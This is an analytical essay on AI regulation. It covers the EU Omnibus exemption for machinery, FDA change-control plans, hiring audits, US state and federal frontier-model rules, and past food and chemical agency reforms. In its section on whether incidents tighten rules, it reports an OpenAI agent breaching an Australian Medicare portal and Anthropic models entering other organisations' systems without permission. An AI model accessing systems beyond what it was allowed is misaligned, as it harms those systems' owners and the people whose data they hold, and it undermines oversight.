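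The brake is a safety component under both the old and new definitions because its purpose is to prevent collisions. This example assumes that machinery law also requires an outside body to assess the brake, because otherwise it would not be high-risk under either version of the Act.

Under the 2024 rules, the maker of a new model would have had to meet the full requirements from 2 August 2027. The training data would have had to suit the places where the forklift works, which presumably means including people half hidden behind boxes. The system would have had to keep logs so that investigators could reconstruct the failure, and the maker would have had to monitor the brake after sale and report serious accidents.

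Under the new rules, none of these duties applies until the Commission's delegated act takes effect, and general machinery law applies in the meantime. DIGITALEUROPE points out that this law already covers risk assessment and reliability, so a brake that regularly failed would probably be illegal anyway. But Ståhl and Romani write that it contains no equivalent duties specific to AI, such as rules on training data, and that standards can explain how to meet legal duties but cannot create them. The maker can still choose to follow standards written for the AI Act. Once the new requirements apply, doing so will count as evidence of compliance until machinery has its own AI standards.

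If the Commission is on time, AI requirements will start applying to the brake and to a medical scanner on the same day. The move to Section B would then have caused no extra delay, because the one-year delay from 2027 to 2028 affects every Annex I product.

Even then, the transfer may be incomplete. The Commission must carry over the core requirements and those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and accident reports. The list omits the Act's duties for companies that use high-risk AI, including an employer's duty to tell workers before introducing it. It also omits a supplier's duty to help the company that builds its AI into a product. The Act no longer imposes these duties on machinery directly, so they seem to disappear unless the Commission adds them or another law covers them. General workplace safety law may partly cover employers' duties. The Act's fines no longer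 apply to machinery either, so penalties will depend on machinery law.

### Is it a gap or less paperwork?

Ståhl and Romani conclude that the change leaves machinery makers without an equivalent AI regime for now and creates an avoidable risk for workers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, takes the opposite view: "The protection is not dropped, it is relocated." DIGITALEUROPE likewise says that only the procedure changes, and that makers will no longer have to prove the same thing twice.

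The claim about duplication is partly right. The Act's wording on risk overlaps with the wording of several product laws but does not match it. Makers also had trouble finding anyone to assess their products. Notified bodies, the private certifiers that governments authorise to assess products, need a separate designation under the AI Act, and only about 20 of the 44 that handle medical devices planned to seek one. A maker that could normally certify its own product cannot do so without harmonised standards for the AI requirements, and most of those standards do not exist yet.

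But DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) overstates the problem when it describes two separate assessments that makers cannot merge. It later acknowledges that the 2024 Act already let one body check both sets of requirements together. This casts doubt on its estimate that a typical smaller company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is also a maximum, and it comes from a group whose members would benefit.

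The Omnibus also reduced duplication for products that stayed in Section A. Certifiers of those products that have shown the necessary competence can assess AI requirements for now, but must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. They can submit a single application under the AI Act and the product law where the product law allows it. The Commission must also request standards that cover both laws. These measures address most of the industry's specific complaints without removing anyone from the Act, so the case for moving machinery is weaker than it was in 2025.

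The unions are therefore right that there is a gap. Whether it closes in 2028 depends on the Commission, and the missed deadlines for standards are not encouraging. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to the Omnibus from the other side. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone its requirements.

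### The equivalence test

Medical devices, toys and the other products left in Section A can still be exempted from particular requirements. Under the new Article 2(13) of the Act, which Recital 5 in the regulation's preamble explains, the Commission may limit a requirement only if the sector's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the change does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the acts that set out these limits by 2 August 2027.

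For example, medical device law already requires the maker of an AI system that looks for tumours in scans to run a risk management system. The Commission might therefore find that the AI Act's risk management duty adds little, though this is uncertain because "risk" means different things in the two laws. The Act's rules on biased training data would probably have to stay unless medical law contains equally strong ones. In either case, the system would remain high-risk and every other requirement would still apply.

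VDMA had proposed a much weaker condition, under which the Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific sector law covered the same risk. Under that wording, even a vague sentence about reliability in a sector law might have displaced the Act's detailed rules on accuracy. Under the final text, an exemption depends on how well the sector law protects people.

Under the regulation, the Commission uses this power by adopting delegated acts. The Parliament or the Council can veto one within three months, or six if they extend the period, and either can withdraw the power altogether. Early accounts of the deal differed on this procedure. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* mentioned implementing acts, which the Council presidency had proposed in an earlier draft. VDMA objected to that proposal because the Council would have very little power to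 stop such acts.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, still sees the power as a back door for future deregulation without a new law (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The worry is reasonable, because the Commission itself decides what counts as equivalent and the regulation gives no method for comparing two laws. But the public is protected by default, since a product stays under the full Act if the Commission does nothing or if one of its acts is vetoed. The certifier TÜV AI.Lab found that eleven of the twelve Section A laws contained no requirements specific to AI, so the Commission should find it hard to justify broad exemptions.

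Lawmakers moved machinery out of Section A without applying the Article 2(13) test, which would have required equivalent protection to be in place first. They told the Commission to write that protection afterwards.

### Who asked for what

The Parliament adopted the industry's most ambitious request on 26 March 2026, when it voted to move all of Section A into Section B. Two weeks earlier, MedTech Europe's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* (2026) had announced a letter in which the medical technology association, DIGITALEUROPE and 44 other groups complained of overlapping rules. VDMA asked for "at least" machinery to move, but said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a halfway solution that created more confusion.

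Germany's government supported the industry. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The centre-right EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament, wanted most industrial AI outside the Act, including AI in medical technology, heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported.

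The opposition was broad too. In April, 32 organisations, including BEUC and European associations of doctors and hospitals, signed an open letter warning of a gap in protection for patients and consumers. The German trade union confederation wrote to the labour minister about people who work alongside machines. Certifiers warned that the rules could be missing for five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE replied that certifiers earn money from mandatory assessments, which is true but does not answer the warning. DIGITALEUROPE's members had money at stake too. Parts of the Commission also preferred to keep the Act horizontal.

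Member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI on 23 April, and the talks collapsed five days later. Conventus Law notes that all three institutions had already agreed on the delay, so the dispute was only about how the Act should fit with product law. On 7 May the institutions agreed to move only machinery. The Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

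### Why machinery and not medical devices?

The official reason, given in Recital 42, is only the "specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules, not that AI is less dangerous in a machine than in a scanner. The explanation that follows is inferred from the record of the negotiations.

The age of the laws may have counted for more than overlap between them in the decision to exempt machinery but not medical devices. The machinery law dates from 2023 and the medical device law from 2017. The machinery law is also probably the only one in which TÜV AI.Lab found AI-specific requirements, so it would have looked like a more natural place to add new ones. Overlap cannot explain the choice, because medical devices had the stronger claim on that ground. Their law already requires clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale, and the shortage of certifiers was best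 documented for them.

Negotiators probably left medical devices out of the Omnibus because the devices had another route to Section B. On 16 December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them there in a separate revision of medical device law, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains, so leaving them out did not mean refusing the industry for good. BVMed, the German medical technology association, had called the separate proposal a more coherent solution. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, BVMed and MedTech Europe had also lobbied for a single pathway under medical law during the Omnibus talks, and DIGITALEUROPE called the result a missed opportunity.

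The Parliament wanted to move everything and the Council nothing, so negotiators needed a compromise. Granting VDMA's request was one small enough for the Council, and it would also have given Germany part of what it wanted. But German pressure alone cannot explain why negotiators chose machinery, because the EPP's demands, which Merz shared, also covered medical technology.

Who opposed each exemption may also have mattered. Doctors and hospitals, who buy and use medical devices, spoke out against exempting them. Machinery's customers are mostly employers, who had little reason to object to cheaper machines, so the resistance came from unions, consumer groups and certifiers. American supplement makers won the supplement law of 1994 partly because their customers supported them, whereas Europe's medical device makers faced organised opposition from theirs. Nobody has published evidence of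 how much this influenced the negotiators.

Public alarm had a clearer effect on another part of the same regulation. At the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok created millions of sexual deepfakes within days, and by May negotiators had agreed to ban tools that make them. No comparable scandal involved an industrial machine or a medical device.

### Developments since the summer

Medical devices may also win an exemption, as machinery did. In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that under the Parliament's plan, devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that go with it. In July, the German Medical Association (2026) made the same objection to the Commission's separate proposal, which it said would free AI devices from most of the Act. Lawmakers could respond as they did for machinery, by attaching a deadline and a duty of consistent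 protection to any medical exemption. They could also delay the exemption until the new medical rules apply, which they did not do for machinery.

Meanwhile the Commission has turned to promoting AI in industry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 18 November its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, described a forthcoming strategy to the AI Board, the body of national representatives that advises on the Act. Commission officials also discussed national schemes for testing autonomous vehicles on real roads, which the Omnibus allows for Section B products. On 30 November the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft of the strategy and called for concrete measures to implement it.

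## How strict are AI rules where each sector's regulator sets its own?

The European Union put machines, toys and medical devices under one AI law, but has since begun to exempt some of them. The United States and Britain have no such law, so AI in a scanner falls under the rules for scanners, and AI that screens job applicants falls under employment and data law. The company that trained the underlying model may not answer to any safety regulator.

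Britain deliberately left AI to its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions, but no new legal powers. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists some of these regulators, including the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for medical products, the Financial Conduct Authority for lenders, and others for aviation, railways, energy and nuclear sites. American agencies also apply existing statutes to AI, and the states have added AI laws of their own.

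### Medical devices

FDA has three main routes to market for a medical device. A maker can use the 510(k) route by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must submit evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. By mid-2025 FDA had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI, and the great majority had come through 510(k).

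Most medical AI therefore reaches patients because it resembles an older product. If a new program finds 85% of the tumours on a set of scans, and the program it is compared with also found 85%, FDA can clear the new one even if nobody has shown that patients live longer when doctors use either. FDA demands much more proof for a new drug. But the AI's maker must still give FDA acceptable test results before the first sale, which is more than American law generally requires of AI in cars, hiring or lending.

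AI fits these routes awkwardly because makers often want to retrain it after sale, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs a new submission. FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. After FDA reviews the plan together with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's summary of the guidance. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. FDA staff had explained the scheme to manufacturers that January in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

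The plan puts a small zone of self-certification inside a system of approval. FDA accepts the test method beforehand, but the maker runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. Much depends on how the plan limits repeated attempts. Suppose it requires a retrained program to find at least 90% of the tumours in 300 scans that contain one. A version that truly finds only 88% would pass by luck about one time in six. If the maker retrains five times without any real improvement and tests each version on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is:

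*1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60%*

A careful plan would set the number of attempts in advance or require a margin above 90%. With these safeguards, the scheme probably protects patients better than the alternative, in which makers delay improvements to avoid the paperwork.

A change FDA made in January 2026 is easier to call dilution. Since 2016, US law has kept some software that advises doctors outside FDA's control, provided the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. FDA had read this exclusion narrowly and usually treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Its revised guidance said it would not enforce the device rules against such software where only one recommendation makes clinical sense. The law has not changed, but fewer products now need FDA's acceptance. FDA reasons that a doctor still stands between the software and the patient, but this protects the patient only if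 the doctor checks the reasons for the advice.

Britain's rules are lighter for the lowest-risk medical devices. Under regulations from 2002, makers certify these devices themselves, and much medical software falls into this class. The government has long planned to move more software into higher classes, where an outside body must assess it. The first change to take effect, in June 2025, was a stronger duty on makers to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

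### Hiring and credit

AI can also harm people by turning them down, and the rules for these decisions focus on what happens afterwards. US federal law already requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. These reasons do not show whether the model treats groups of applicants differently.

Colorado tried to deal with this in advance with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination by high-risk systems, including those used for jobs and loans. The legislature delayed the Act after heavy criticism from industry. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the Act on May 14, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing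 requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer on the state laws, describes its main duties. Companies must tell people when a system helps to make an important decision about them. If a company refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain the system's part in the decision, and the person can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state attorney general enforces the law, individuals cannot sue, and through 2029 companies get a chance to correct a violation before they pay a penalty. No official checks a system before a company uses it. The new law keeps much of the 2024 Act's scope but drops most of the proof that the Act required from companies, and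 Colorado made the change before any company had to comply.

New York City does ask for evidence first. Since July 2023, an employer there may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

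If a tool picks 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under an old federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require it to stop using the tool. Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. The state comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The pattern is similar to that of radon in British basements, except that here the evidence was mostly on public websites.

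Federal pressure has weakened too. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal outcomes alone, which are the cases an impact ratio would support.

The British rule that matters most for hiring and credit is in data protection law, which the Information Commissioner enforces across every industry, rather than in a sector regulator's rules. People used to have a right, with a few exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine made alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that right, and since February 2026 employers and lenders may let software decide by itself as long as they tell people, let them object and give them access to a human who can reconsider. Stricter limits remain where the decision relies on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity.

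Before starting, the company must write its own assessment of the risks to people's data and rights. It has to consult the Commissioner only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, so the company itself decides whether anyone else reviews the system. Britain and Colorado began with opposite approaches but now have much the same rules, which require companies to inform people and reconsider decisions but involve almost no outside checking beforehand.

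### A model that belongs to no sector

General-purpose models are harder to regulate under this system because regulators divide products by use. FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so, as with ephedrine, which rules apply to a product depends on how the seller markets it. A company that sells a model as a tool for reading X-rays needs FDA's clearance. If another company sells a general chatbot that can also comment on uploaded X-rays, FDA's rules will probably not apply as long as the company does not promote it for that purpose.

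Approving one product does not fix a fault in the model it uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that failures in the design of a widely used model can spread to every product built on it. If a hospital, a bank and a forklift maker all use software that relies on the same model, their three regulators may each find a problem the model causes, but none can order the developer to fix the model, and none has to tell the others what it found.

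### What Washington asks of developers

So far, the federal government has only asked developers to cooperate. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can attack computer systems. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

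An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the cut the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. The order is an example of a voluntary scheme shaped by lobbying, though companies could have refused the 90-day review too.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finalised the framework in August and gave no details. It remained unpublished in September. Gold's (2026) *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* reported that two Democratic senators wrote to officials in October to ask how far the industry had influenced it. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it, but there is much less reason to hide the terms on which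 companies take part. Outsiders cannot judge how strict an unpublished rule is, or tell whether a later version weakens it.

On September 29 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order imposes no safety duties. The same day, he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a more substantive accord.

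*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems. Banks and listed companies organise their controls in a similar way. But a bank's auditor works to published standards and a regulator can punish the bank, whereas each AI company can choose both its auditor and what the auditor measures. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

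*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Amodei's description is more accurate. The accord's text allows that lawmakers may one day turn its measures into law, and a written list of controls would make that easier. Until then, a signatory that drops the outside audit risks embarrassment but not a fine.

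### State laws, and the attempt to override them

The binding American rules on frontier models, the most capable AI models, come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's law imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law aimed at the largest developers.

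These laws require disclosure more than safety. A developer must say how it assesses dangerous capabilities and follow that process, but the state does not limit the risk the developer may accept or approve the model before release. California's penalties are also small for the companies concerned. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's yearly revenue. The duty to report incidents is probably more useful than the fines, because regulators cannot respond to incidents they don't know about.

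The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws without a federal statute. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), issued on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to override state law. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, but a lawsuit costs a state money whoever wins, and Colorado rewrote its Act while one was pending.

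Congress does have the power to override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft left states free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange for blocking state laws, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, far more than California's fines.

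Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft "takes the current floor" on state laws and makes it a ceiling. The dates partly support him, since a state that saw a new danger in 2027 could not have acted on it until about 2030. But the draft also offered an enforceable national duty where none exists, and most people live in states with no frontier AI law.

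In July the two sponsors and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would add independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: openness about risk, independent audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed to let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, so Trahan's version has better prospects there than in the summer, though it would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

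The EU's AI Act instead gives these models their own chapter, which binds developers directly, whichever sector uses the model. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

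### For and against the sector regulators

The best argument for sector regulators is that much of AI's risk depends on how it is used. A fact invented by a model does far more harm in a prescription than in a poem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours stronger rules, also writes that many risks come from how a specific system works in practice, not from what the base model can do. An FDA reviewer knows which tumours doctors tend to miss, and a bank examiner knows how lenders hide bad loans. Sector regulators also have inspectors, courts familiar with their work and companies used to responding to them. A new AI agency would need years to match that.

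The argument works only where there is a capable regulator. No single regulator oversees recruitment in Britain, and in the United States the task is divided among federal, state and city bodies with different powers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler, EPIC's director, questioned at a December 1 debate in Washington whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Uneven powers are a problem even among agencies that have experts. The FDA can keep a device off the market, but OSHA must first prove that a risk is significant. OSHA can also act against the employer who bought a machine but seldom against the company that trained its software.

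This last gap seems to me the most serious, because a regulator that learns how neural networks behave still cannot order changes from a company outside its jurisdiction. Sector regulators could still press developers indirectly. If the FDA refused every device whose maker could not get test data from the model's developer, developers who wanted hospital customers would supply the data. This approach depends on the regulator's power to refuse, so it would hardly work in hiring, where no permission is needed.

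### What the older sectors predict

The earlier evidence suggests that rules tend to be strict when the maker has to prove safety, disasters are visible and easy to trace, the people a rule protects have organisations to speak for them, and a single regulator is responsible. The table marks each of these four conditions for five uses of AI. Three or four "yes" marks predict strict rules, two predict moderate rules, and one or none predicts weak rules. The present rules in the table are American unless marked otherwise.

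| AI in | Maker must prove safety? | Visible disasters? | Organised beneficiaries? | Single regulator? | Prediction | Present rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes | No, missed diagnoses are hard to trace | Yes, doctors and patients' groups | Yes, FDA | Strict | Review before sale, mostly by comparison with older devices |
| Machinery | No, OSHA must prove the risk | No, accidents happen one at a time | Yes, unions | Yes, OSHA, but only over employers | Moderate | General workplace duties; in the EU, AI requirements due in 2028 |
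| Cars | No | Yes | No | No, NHTSA and the states | Weak | Self-certification and crash reports |
| Hiring | No | No, applicants rarely know why they lost | Yes, unions and civil-rights groups | No | Weak | Notice and explanation; an audit in New York City |
| General-purpose models | No | Yes, companies and the press report incidents by name | No, the public at large | No | Weak | Voluntary federally; disclosure in some states; binding duties in the EU |

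The marks are judgements, and adding them up assumes that a visible disaster matters exactly as much as having a single regulator, which nobody has shown. Using the first column to predict strictness is also close to circular, because who must prove safety is itself part of how strict a rule is. The column is still useful for showing that AI inherits its burden of proof from laws that were not written with neural networks in mind. AI in a scanner comes under the burden that Congress placed on device makers in 1976, and AI in a car comes under the one it placed on NHTSA in 1966.

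Medicine and cars fit the prediction. So does hiring, apart from the New York City audit, which is stricter on paper than predicted but not well enforced. Machinery does not fit. Unions are well organised and the regulator is clear, yet neither the United States nor, for now, the EU has binding AI requirements for industrial machines. Unions in the EU opposed the exemption and lost. If the EU's 2028 requirements arrive on time, machinery will move back to about where the table puts it.

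The table's predictors for general-purpose models are the same in Europe and the United States, so they cannot explain why the rules differ so much. European lawmakers were already negotiating a cross-sector AI law when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they could add a chapter on these models to it. The American states that acted had no such bill under way, but their legislatures wanted one. One mark in the table is also open to dispute, because campaign groups do speak for the public on AI. If they count as organised beneficiaries, the prediction rises to moderate, which is roughly what California has.

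### Does an incident tighten the rules?

The table lists visible incidents as a reason to expect stricter rules, and Australia is a test case. In December 2025 its government dropped a plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, much as Britain does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that by November the government was planning tighter rules.

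That change of direction came within a year of the decision to do without new rules, and after an incident that did little damage. It supports the view that alarm depends on whether people can see the cause. In this case there was a named company, a named government service and a long silence to be angry about. The three-month delay also matters because a government that required developers to report within days could have reacted in June.

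But plans can be narrowed before they become rules, as EPA's proposed pesticide bans were. The American response to much the same events is also a reason for caution. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. The accord that followed includes a promise that models will not hack in unintended ways, but it is not binding. In the EU, by contrast, the deepfake scandal led to a legal ban within months, partly because an amendment to the AI Act had already been proposed.

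It seems that an incident gets a government's attention, and the response then depends on which laws are already in progress, as with the American drug law of 1938. Australia had none in progress, having dropped its plan the year before. If it still adopts a rule on developers, that will be stronger evidence that incidents lead to regulation than the European ban is. If it only tightens security at Medicare, other government portals will be about as exposed as the last one was.

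## Would one rule for all sectors hold up better?

Medical, financial and workplace regulators may all depend on the same AI model, though none of them has power over the company that trained it. Governments faced similar gaps in food and chemical regulation long before AI, and they have tried four remedies. Some merged agencies, some required agencies to coordinate, some set a minimum standard for every sector, and some let a sector keep its own rules only if those rules protected people at least as well as the general ones did.

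### Merging the food agencies

In 2005 GAO studied seven countries that had recently consolidated their food safety work: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The extent of consolidation varied. Denmark put nearly all of the work, including inspections, into one national agency. Germany set up a lead agency that writes general rules, but its 16 federal states still oversee the inspections that local governments carry out.

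Officials in all seven countries said the change had helped or soon would, and representatives of industry and consumers mostly agreed. They mentioned fewer duplicate inspections, clearer responsibilities and more consistent enforcement. Dutch officials expected to cut administrative and management staff by a quarter. But no country had compared its new system with its old one, and officials could not tell whether the change had reduced illness, because too many other things affect illness rates. Many of the people GAO interviewed worked for the new agencies and had little reason to criticize them.

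The Department of Agriculture objected that GAO could not say whether fewer people fell ill, which was the department's main question. The objection is sound, although the department had a stake, because bills then before Congress would have taken away its meat inspectors. GAO returned to the subject in 2008 but did not evaluate how well the countries managed their systems, according to CIDRAP's *GAO looks abroad for food-safety oversight lessons*. The best figures in the 2005 report come from a survey in New Zealand a year after its merger. Most respondents thought food safety standards were improving, but only a third were confident in monitoring and enforcement.

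A merger also leaves the underlying laws unchanged unless the legislature rewrites them. If Congress combined FSIS with FDA's food programme and did nothing else, the merged agency's inspectors would still visit the sausage maker every working day and the cheese maker every three years.

### Britain's agency after mad cow disease

Britain had the clearest reason to merge. Mad cow disease had spread through its cattle, and by early 1999 the human form had killed 35 people. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both food safety and promoting the food industry, and many consumers believed it favoured the industry. In April 2000 the Food Standards Agency, which had no duty to promote food or farming, took over food safety. It absorbed the meat inspectors and gained the power to audit local councils' inspections of other food businesses, which no central body had overseen before.

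Industry representatives told GAO that attention had shifted from the industry to consumers. They also complained that the agency tested products and published the results without consulting the companies. That complaint is probably better evidence of the agency's independence than praise would be.

Ten years later, in 2010, a new government partly undid the merger by moving policy on the composition and authenticity of food to the environment department, and nutritional labelling to the health department. In January 2013, Irish officials found horse DNA in beef products from British supermarkets. Selling horse as beef is an authenticity problem, but the meat might also have contained a veterinary drug, which would have made it a safety problem too. The National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013) reports that some of the agency's staff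 and some councils were unsure at first which department was in charge, and that the split had weakened intelligence sharing.

The split does not explain why nobody in Britain had been testing food for horsemeat. The authorities had last done so in 2003, so the agency had already gone about seven years without checking when it was split. The Irish authority tested because beef had become much more expensive while shop prices had not risen to match, and horsemeat had become cheaper, so fraud would be profitable. The number of official food samples in England also fell by about a quarter from 2009–10, partly because councils had less to spend. A single agency makes it clear whom to call, but it may still not think to test for a problem or have the money to do so.

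The agency's freedom from commercial duties has also eroded a little. In July 2026 it agreed priorities for supporting economic growth with the Department of Health and Social Care, set out in the department's *Food Standards Agency (FSA) economic growth goals* (2026). Supporting growth is a milder aim than the old ministry's duty to promote food producers, but it is also a commercial one. At the same time, the agency wants more data from large food companies, a gap that the National Audit Office criticised in 2013. Its board will review the proposals in March 2027, according to *FSA pushes for Big Food data in massive food safety overhaul* (Grylls, 2026).

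Enforcement figures are hard to interpret. Formal food hygiene actions in England fell from 3,037 to 2,900 over the year to April 2026, while written warnings rose from 81,300 to 86,741 (Whitworth, 2026, *UK report reveals enforcement and control trends*). Inspectors may have become more lenient, or they may have met fewer serious offenders.

### Four agencies and a liaison group

The Bush administration considered merging the American food agencies in 2002 and decided to improve coordination instead. Coordination is easier because each agency keeps its staff, budget and law. The best-known attempt to coordinate safety regulation began in 1977, when EPA, OSHA, FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers household goods, formed the Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group. President Carter welcomed their common approach to toxic substances and expected it to make their work "both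 more effective and less burdensome" (Carter, 1977, *Memorandum for the Heads of Four Agencies on Toxic and Hazardous Substances*).

Resources for the Future's *Issues in toxic substances control* describes the group's work on some two dozen substances, including asbestos and vinyl chloride. The group also wrote common guidelines for deciding whether a chemical causes cancer, which a presidential council adopted in 1979. The National Academies later called these guidelines "short-lived". The Reagan administration had disbanded the group by June 1982, when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, referred to it as "former".

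The liaison group had been working on the smaller part of the problem. ACUS's *Federal Regulation of Cancer-Causing Chemicals* (1982) found that the agencies' criteria for identifying carcinogens did not conflict. Where their decisions looked hard to reconcile, it was usually because their legislation differed, which no liaison group can change.

Agencies can share the same scientific evidence and still regulate differently, as they did with formaldehyde, a chemical in glues and foam insulation. After an industry-funded laboratory found that it gave rats nasal cancer, a panel of government scientists reviewed the evidence for all four agencies. In February 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted to ban formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. That month EPA declined to give the chemical priority for regulation, and OSHA had just refused a union's request for an emergency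 limit. A court overturned the insulation ban in 1983. The agencies differed in their politics as well as their laws. The new president could dismiss the heads of EPA and OSHA at will, while the consumer commissioners had fixed terms.

The agencies also had reasons to keep their assessments separate. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 1983 National Academies study, lists several: policymakers wanted to keep their discretion, each agency dealt with a different kind of exposure, and the agencies' priorities and schedules seldom matched. The liaison group did no risk assessments of its own, so agencies lost very little when it disappeared.

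Later groups have failed in similar ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)*, written by former officials, attributes these failures to agencies protecting their legal authority, a lack of money, and the habit of weakening proposals until no member objects. It also describes how much can depend on one person. The United States and the EU had negotiated for nearly eight years over sharing health data for research when the American health department's expert died. The department did not appoint a successor, and the talks effectively ended.

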